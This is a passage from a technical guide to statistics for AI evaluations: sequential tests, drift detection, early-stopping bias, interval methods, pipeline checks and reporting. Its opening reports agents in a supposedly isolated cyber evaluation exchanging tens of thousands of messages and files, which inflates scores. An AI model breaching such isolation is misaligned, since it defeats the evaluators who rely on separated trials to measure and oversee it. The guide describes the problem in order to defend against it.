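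Agents can affect each other much more directly through shared files or memory, or through a network. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Suppose an agent working alone solves 10% of certain tasks, and the evaluator uses the earlier bet against a success rate of at most 10%. The first agent to succeed posts its method, and every later agent succeeds by using it. Within 31 trials, the evaluator's wealth reaches $20 about 92% of the time, even though the null hypothesis is true for an agent working alone. To prevent this, each trial needs a fresh environment with no access to the other trials, and the evaluator should check the network logs afterwards. If agents did communicate, the whole group counts as one trial.

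### Graders that change

A grader changes when someone fixes a scoring script or a provider updates the judge model. If this happens between model A's trials and model B's, it has the same effect as a change to the service.

In the caching experiment, the first scoring script accepted only the answer format that the prompt had asked for, and it marked 13% to 37% of responses wrong for their formatting alone. These errors reversed the apparent ranking of the compression levels and roughly quadrupled the number of answers whose correctness seemed to change. Because the experimenters had saved every response, they could regrade them all without running the model again.

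Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, builds this into its three-part version numbers, such as 4.0.0. A change to the first number means that the tasks, tools or resources have changed and evaluators must rerun the trials. A change to the second means that only the grading has changed, so evaluators need only regrade the saved trials. If only the third number changes, the old results are still usable.

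Testing both models on the same version of the benchmark matters most. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. Comparing one agent's old score with another's new score could therefore be wrong by as much as 12 points, while comparing them on either version alone would give much the same result.

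If the judge is a model behind an API, the evaluator can have it regrade the same small set of saved responses at every look. Individual grades may vary between looks without harm as long as their average stays roughly the same. If the average shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge has probably changed, and the evaluator should regrade every response with a single version of the judge. Looks already taken with the old grades still count towards alpha.

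### Prompts sorted by difficulty

If a benchmark file lists its easy items first, running both models on the same prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose B is 4 points better than A on the easy half of a 1,000-prompt benchmark and 4 points worse on the hard half, so the two are equally good overall. If their results differ on a fifth of the prompts and the evaluator runs an ordinary 5% test after the easy half, B will come out significantly better about 52% of the time.

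Shuffling the prompts prevents this, but Inspect, the AISI evaluation framework that runs optstop, leaves shuffling off by default. Pilditch recommends turning it on unless the evaluator can guarantee that the order is unrelated to difficulty or anything else that affects scores.

### Memory limits and busy servers

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory, processing power and time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model and six levels of resources:

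| Resources allowed | Trials ending in an infrastructure error | Success rate compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | no significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agents were using the extra resources to solve more tasks.

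A fixed limit doesn't break exchangeability, although it affects what the success rate means. The distribution changes if someone raises the limit halfway through, or if trials running at the same time compete for memory, in which case trials from a busy hour tend to fail together. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of API traffic, but hasn't measured the effect.

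Anthropic recommends running evaluations at different times and on different days. It also suggests giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the run, so that a brief spike in memory use doesn't end it. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the setups are documented and matched.

Rerunning crashed trials may be unfair because some crashes result from the model's own choices. On one task, some models began by installing a large collection of software and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the memory limit. The plan's rule for crashes should therefore be the same for every model.

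### Runs that finish before the others

Successful agent runs often finish before failed ones, so bets shouldn't follow the order in which results arrive. For the same reason, an interim look that counts only finished runs can overstate the success rate.

Suppose an evaluator starts 200 runs of model A at once, and 60 of them will eventually succeed. After two hours, 90% of the runs that will succeed have finished, but only 30% of those that will fail have. That gives 54 successes and 42 failures, a success rate of 56% among finished runs instead of 30% across all 200. If failed runs end quickly in refusals or crashes, the bias can instead lower the measured success rate.

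Comparisons have the same problem if one model is slower. Suppose model B also succeeds in 60 of 200 runs, but only half of its successes and 30% of its failures finish within two hours. Its apparent success rate at that point is 42%, and a 5% test finds a difference between these equally good models a little under half the time. Real models differ this much in the amount of work they do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5's running times also varied widely.

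As with bets, the remedy is to take trials in the order they started. To check the results after 100 trials, the evaluator waits until the first 100 started have all finished, and ignores any later ones that are already done. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, so the wait could be long. A two-hour limit would shorten it, but the success rate would then be the share of tasks solved within two hours.

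When the evaluation stops at a look, some later runs will still be under way. The evaluator can leave out every run that started after the look's last trial, including finished ones, or let them all finish and include them in the estimate. Keeping the finished runs and cancelling the rest would bring the bias back. If the late results weaken the finding, the rejection still stands, because the test's false positive rate applies to the decision made at the look.

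### Testing exchangeability during the run

An evaluator can also test for drift as the results come in. The null hypothesis is that the scores are exchangeable, and rejecting it is a warning of possible drift.

The fair bets described earlier can't do this if they use the scores directly. Suppose each trial passes or fails, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by B(1) after a pass and B(0) after a failure. Independent trials with a constant success rate p are exchangeable whatever p is, so the bet has to be fair for every p:

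p × B(1) + (1 − p) × B(0) = 1.

This is possible only if B(1) and B(0) both equal 1, in which case the wealth never changes. The rules also allow bets that lose on average, but then neither multiplier can be above 1. In both cases the wealth never grows, so the test has no power.

The solution is to bet on less information than the full scores contain. Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Group Invariance through Conformal Prediction*, use the rank of each new score among all the scores so far. If the scores are exchangeable, the tenth score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, whatever the earlier ranks were. This is true for every exchangeable distribution, so a bet on ranks can be fair for all of them and still make money when scores drift.

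Let R be the new score's rank, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with ties broken at random (most pass-or-fail scores tie). Under the null hypothesis, R is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A gambler who suspects that scores are rising can multiply the wealth by 0.5 + R after each trial, a factor that averages 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler can use any other factor that meets this condition, and can adjust it using earlier ranks. As before, the evaluator raises the alarm at $20, which limits false alarms to 5%. Tests of this kind are called conformal tests.

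Koning explains that a test based on less information gains power because it has to be valid at fewer stopping times. An evaluator who also watches the scores can still rely on the 5% limit, because that limit applies to the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20. But if the evaluator uses the scores to decide when to stop, the expected wealth at that point may be above $1.

For pass-or-fail scores there is an alternative that uses the scores themselves, which Koning traces to Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues. By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable series of passes and failures that could continue forever behaves like flips of one coin drawn from a bag of bent coins. The evaluator plays a separate game against every possible coin and counts only the lowest wealth. The game against the actual coin is fair, and the lowest wealth can't exceed the wealth in that game, so it is an e-process. It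 equals

(probability of the results under the suspected pattern)/(highest probability that any one coin gives them).

Suppose the evaluator suspects that results come in streaks, and decides beforehand to bet as if each result has a 0.8 probability of repeating the previous one. Under that assumption, the probability of six failures followed by five passes is 0.5 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 1.3%. The best-fitting coin lands on "pass" 5/11 of the time. With that coin, the probability of the same sequence is 0.05%. The ratio of the two probabilities gives a wealth of about $26, so the alarm goes off.

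An alarm doesn't show what caused it, because running the same prompt several times in a row also produces streaks, and an attacker who learns can produce them.

### What the absence of an alarm doesn't prove

In the example where A ran in week one and B in week two, the service changed between the two sets of trials. The scores within each model are exchangeable, so testing each model's scores separately almost never raises an alarm, however many trials there are. Testing all 800 scores together could detect the change, but it would also raise an alarm if B really were better.

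Even with interleaving, small changes are hard to detect. Suppose the success rate rises from 20% to 25% halfway through the 800 trials. A gambler who bets on ranks and knows exactly when the change happened and how large it was would typically end with only about $4. Yet the same change produced a false positive 39% of the time when it fell between the two models' trials. A jump to 40% is much easier to detect and would typically trigger the alarm after about 30 more trials.

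These tests also miss any problem that is the same from the first trial to the last. If every agent could read a leaked solution from the start, the scores would be too high but still exchangeable.

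## Reporting a result after an early stop

Even if the trials are exchangeable and the thresholds are correct, evaluations that stop early because of a difference overstate its size on average. A valid test only limits how often an evaluator declares a difference that doesn't exist, so the evaluator can still overstate a real one in the final report.

### Why the difference comes out too large

The observed gap between two models is the true gap plus luck. When luck favours the better model, the gap crosses the stopping threshold sooner. Otherwise the evaluation continues, and later trials dilute the bad luck. The gap measured at an early stop therefore tends to be too large. For the same reason, if an evaluation stops at its first success, on trial N, 1/N is on average too high an estimate of the success rate.

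Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, measured the effect using the design of a real drug trial, which compared a cannabis extract with a placebo for muscle stiffness. The trial had one interim look with an O'Brien–Fleming threshold. To stop there, the share of patients who got relief had to differ by at least 15.8 percentage points. They simulated 100,000 trials for each of three true differences:

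| True difference (points) | Trials that stopped early | Average estimate if stopped early | Average estimate if continued | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 18.8 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 37% | 19.7 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| 18 | 65% | 21.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

When the true difference was 10 points, the average estimate from trials that stopped early was nearly double that, because no trial could stop early with an estimate below 15.8. The trials that continued underestimated the difference, and the two errors almost cancelled in the overall average.

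The bias matters most to someone who reads a single early-stopped result, or who collects only such results. Someone who averages all of a team's evaluations, including those that ran to the end, gets an average close to the true value. Leaving out the early-stopped ones would make that average too low.

The bias also affects other measures correlated with the one that triggered the stop. If an evaluation stops because B passes more tasks than A, B's lead in partial credit will probably be too large as well.

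### Adjusted estimates and their costs

An ordinary 95% interval calculated at the stop may contain the true difference less than 95% of the time. It can also exclude zero when the sequential test hasn't rejected the null hypothesis. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) describes several replacements.

The simplest is the repeated confidence interval, which is

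estimate ± (threshold at that look) × (standard error).

A repeated confidence interval excludes zero exactly when the test rejects. There is a 95% probability that every interval from the planned looks contains the true difference, so the interval remains valid even if the evaluator ignores the stopping rule. It is wider than an ordinary 95% interval, extending 4.56 standard errors each way instead of 1.96 at the first of five O'Brien–Fleming looks. The method doesn't provide an estimate corrected for early stopping, so evaluators usually report the observed difference with the interval.

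A median-unbiased estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. To compute it, the evaluator finds the true difference that would give a result at least as strong as the observed one exactly half the time. This requires ranking the possible results. Under the usual "stagewise" ranking, crossing the upper threshold at an earlier look always counts as stronger evidence, and a larger test statistic counts as stronger within the same look. Replacing one half with 2.5% and 97.5% gives the ends of a 95% interval. This interval is usually narrower than the repeated one, but it needs special software and is valid only if the evaluator followed the stopping rule.

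Median-unbiased estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low across all possible evaluations, including those that continue. They therefore do little to correct for an early stop, and at the first look they don't change the estimate. Conditional estimates correct for the look at which the evaluation ended, and they can be very different from median-unbiased ones. The real cannabis trial narrowly missed its interim threshold, continued, and ended with an observed difference of 13.7 points. The median-unbiased estimate was 13.4, while two conditional estimates were 17.2 and 19.1. The conditional estimates were higher because a trial can continue only if its early results fall short of the threshold.

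In the simulations with a true difference of 14 points, the conditional estimates had standard errors about a third larger than the ordinary estimate's. The 2022 paper slightly favours conditional estimates but reports no consensus. The plan should name the main estimate in advance, because an evaluator could otherwise pick the most flattering one.

A confidence sequence is the natural choice for an evaluation that can stop after any trial. It is usually wider than a repeated interval, and the average at its centre is still biased.

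Few people use any of these corrections. In one review, three of the 46 drug trials that stopped early disclosed a correction for bias. The AI evaluation framework from Arviv and colleagues adjusts its intervals for the interim looks but returns an uncorrected score when it stops.

### Two models on 300 prompts

A complete example, with invented results, shows how much the choice matters. A team wants to know whether model B is better than model A at tasks from a large bank. Before the first trial, it writes this plan:

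- **Data:** 300 prompts, drawn from the bank and shuffled, with one pass-or-fail trial per model on each prompt.
- **Null hypothesis:** the two models have equal success rates on the bank, tested two-sided with an alpha of 5%.
- **Looks:** after 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 prompts.
- **Thresholds:** O'Brien–Fleming, which are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.
- **Estimate:** the observed difference, with a repeated 95% confidence interval.

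If the models disagree on about 24% of prompts, this design has about 80% power to detect a true difference of 8 points.

Let b be the number of prompts that only B has passed, c the number that only A has passed, and n the number of prompts so far. The observed gap is (b − c)/n. If the success rates are equal, its standard error is about √(b + c)/n, so the test statistic is

Z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

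| Prompts | Only B passed | Only A passed | Gap (points) | Z | Threshold | Repeated 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.58 | 4.56 | −23.0 to 29.7 | Continue |
| 120 | 20 | 8 | 10.0 | 2.27 | 3.23 | −4.2 to 24.2 | Continue |
| 180 | 31 | 12 | 10.6 | 2.90 | 2.63 | 1.0 to 20.1 | Stop |

At the second look, an evaluator using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 would have declared B the winner, but under the plan the evaluation continues. At the third look, B leads by 19 prompts, the standard error is √43/180, or 3.64 points, and Z is 19/√43, or 2.90. That exceeds the plan's threshold of 2.63, so the team rejects the null hypothesis and stops without running the last 120 prompts.

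Other methods would have given these results at the same point:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignoring the looks | 10.6 | 3.4 to 17.7 |
| Median-unbiased, stagewise | 10.5 | 3.3 to 17.6 |
| Repeated confidence interval | 10.6 | 1.0 to 20.1 |
| Confidence sequence | 10.6 | −0.6 to 21.7 |

The first two rows are nearly identical because O'Brien–Fleming thresholds rarely stop an evaluation before the third look. The interval in the last row uses a standard mixture for normal data, tuned to be narrowest at 300 prompts. It still includes zero, so a team relying on it would have continued the evaluation.

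None of these methods makes 10.6 points a good estimate of B's advantage. With this much disagreement between the models, an evaluation can stop at the third look only if the gap is at least about 9.6 points. Under the normal approximation behind the thresholds, the average gap among evaluations that stop there in B's favour is 11.5 points if B is really 8 points better and 10.6 points if the models are equally good.

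The size of the gap therefore adds very little evidence once you know when the evaluation stopped. Most of the evidence comes from its stopping at this look in B's favour, which happens about 26% of the time if B is 8 points better and about 0.4% of the time if the models are equal.

If the team needs to know how much better B is, it can run the remaining 120 prompts and estimate the gap from those alone. Luck in the first 180 can't bias that estimate, but its ordinary 95% interval would be about ±8.7 points, and the saving would be gone. If the team only has to choose a model, it can stop and report:

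> The plan allowed up to 300 prompts from the task bank, with an interim analysis after every 60 and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for a two-sided 5% test. The evaluation stopped at the third analysis, after 180 prompts, because the test statistic crossed the threshold (Z = 2.90, threshold 2.63). Model A passed 99 prompts (55.0%) and model B passed 118 (65.6%), a difference of 10.6 percentage points (repeated 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 20.1). Model B is most likely better on tasks from this bank, but 10.6 points probably overstates its advantage because the evaluation stopped when the observed difference was large enough to cross the threshold.

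"Most likely better" is close to the wording Mathieu and colleagues use in the AdaStop paper. They point out that, strictly speaking, a test of equality doesn't rank the agents.

### Checking the pipeline before use

A correct plan doesn't help if the code implementing it has a bug, such as looking up the wrong threshold or counting the same batch twice. The team can check by running the whole pipeline on data with no difference and counting how often it declares one.

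The cheap way is to replay stored results, perhaps from an earlier pair of models on similar prompts:

1. For each prompt, flip a fair coin and swap the two models' scores if it lands heads.
2. Shuffle the prompts and feed them through the same code that will run the real evaluation, including every look.
3. Record whether the code declares a winner.
4. Repeat 1,000 times with fresh coin flips and a fresh order.

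If the true false positive rate is 5%, about 50 of 1,000 replays will end in a false stop. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.69 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.4 points, so anything from 37 to 63 false stops is consistent with a 5% rate. Code that mistakenly used 1.96 at all five looks would produce about 140. Smaller errors are harder to detect, since a pipeline with a true rate of 6% would still produce 37 to 63 false stops about two times in three. Narrowing the margin to ±0.5 points takes about 7,300 replays.

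The same replays can test power and estimation. Suppose the stored models disagree on 24% of prompts. If the code counts each of those prompts as a win for B with probability two thirds instead of one half, B has a true advantage of 8 points. The pipeline should then declare a winner about 80% of the time, and the team can measure how far the estimates after early stops exceed 8 and how often the intervals contain 8.

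The more expensive way to check the false positive rate is to run a model against itself, with one copy labelled A and the other B. This can catch faults that a test on stored scores would miss, such as a configuration file that gives B a longer time limit. But one full comparison takes 600 model runs, so few teams can afford many. If a team ran twenty and none stopped falsely, it could conclude only that the false positive rate is below about 14%.

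Both checks miss problems that appear only when the models differ. If a judge favours B's writing style, that bias doesn't affect the comparison when A and B are the same model, and random swaps spread it evenly over both labels. Swapping also hides the effect of a service change between A's trials and B's. Because swapping makes the two score distributions identical, it can't reveal that a test fails when the means are equal but the distributions differ.

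As in a permutation test, the code should swap the labels for whole groups of related prompts together. Otherwise the replays can show a false positive rate of 5% when the real rate is much higher. A single model tested against a threshold has no labels to swap, so the team has to simulate scores at the threshold rate.

Replays also leave out the decisions people make during an evaluation. The code may stop falsely 5% of the time, but a manager who asks for another 100 prompts after a near miss will raise that rate.

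### What an outsider needs to see

In medicine, *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020) extends the general reporting checklist for randomised trials to trials with planned changes based on interim data, including early stopping. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general checklist. ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists the adaptive extension for use alongside the new version in its own guide, also titled *CONSORT 2025 statement*.

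Most of the extension carries over to AI evaluations with little change. The table applies its main items to the 300-prompt example, supposing that the team also kept the interim results hidden and ran the replays:

| ACE item | What to report | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 3b | Type of design, and the data that can trigger a stop | Group sequential test on the paired difference |
| 7a | Maximum size, alpha and power | 300 prompts, 5%, and 80% for an 8-point difference |
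| 7b | Thresholds, whether they are binding, and planned and actual looks | Five thresholds, no futility rule, looks at 60, 120 and 180 |
| 3c | Unplanned changes, and whether anyone had seen results first | None |
| 11c | Who could see interim results | A script returned only "continue" or "stop" |
| 12b | How the estimate and interval allow for stopping | Uncorrected difference, repeated interval |
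| 14c | The decision at each look, and any rule the team overruled | Continue, continue, stop |
| 15b | Whether the stages were comparable | Task types, dates and model versions for each batch |
| 17c | The interim results behind each decision | The counts at all three looks |
| 24b | Where to find the full analysis plan and any simulations | Dated plan, code and replay results |

An unplanned stop, for example because the money ran out, belongs under a separate item (14b), along with who made the decision. The report should explain what happened to any runs still going when the evaluation stopped. Under the extension, the abstract should also include the decision, so an AI report should mention the early stop wherever it gives the headline score.

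Drug trials often fall short on these points. Dimairo and colleagues cite a review in which 52 of 68 trials didn't disclose how they kept interim results from influencing the people running the trial.

An AI evaluation can report more than a drug trial, because it can often publish every score without exposing any patient's records. If the scores for each prompt are listed in the order the evaluation used the prompts, an outsider can recompute Z at every look and rerun the label-swapping check. If the prompts have to stay secret, numbered scores with template or family labels are enough to do both.

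The report should also include the random seed that set the prompt order. Arviv and colleagues note that stopping points depend on observed performance, so results may vary from run to run. Another team that shuffles the same 300 prompts differently might stop at the fourth look, or never, even if neither team made a mistake.

An outsider can't tell from the scores whether the team had already seen them when it chose the thresholds, or whether it ran three other comparisons and reported only this one. To check, the outsider needs a plan with a date that someone else can confirm, such as a public registration made before the first trial, and a list of every evaluation the team started under that plan.
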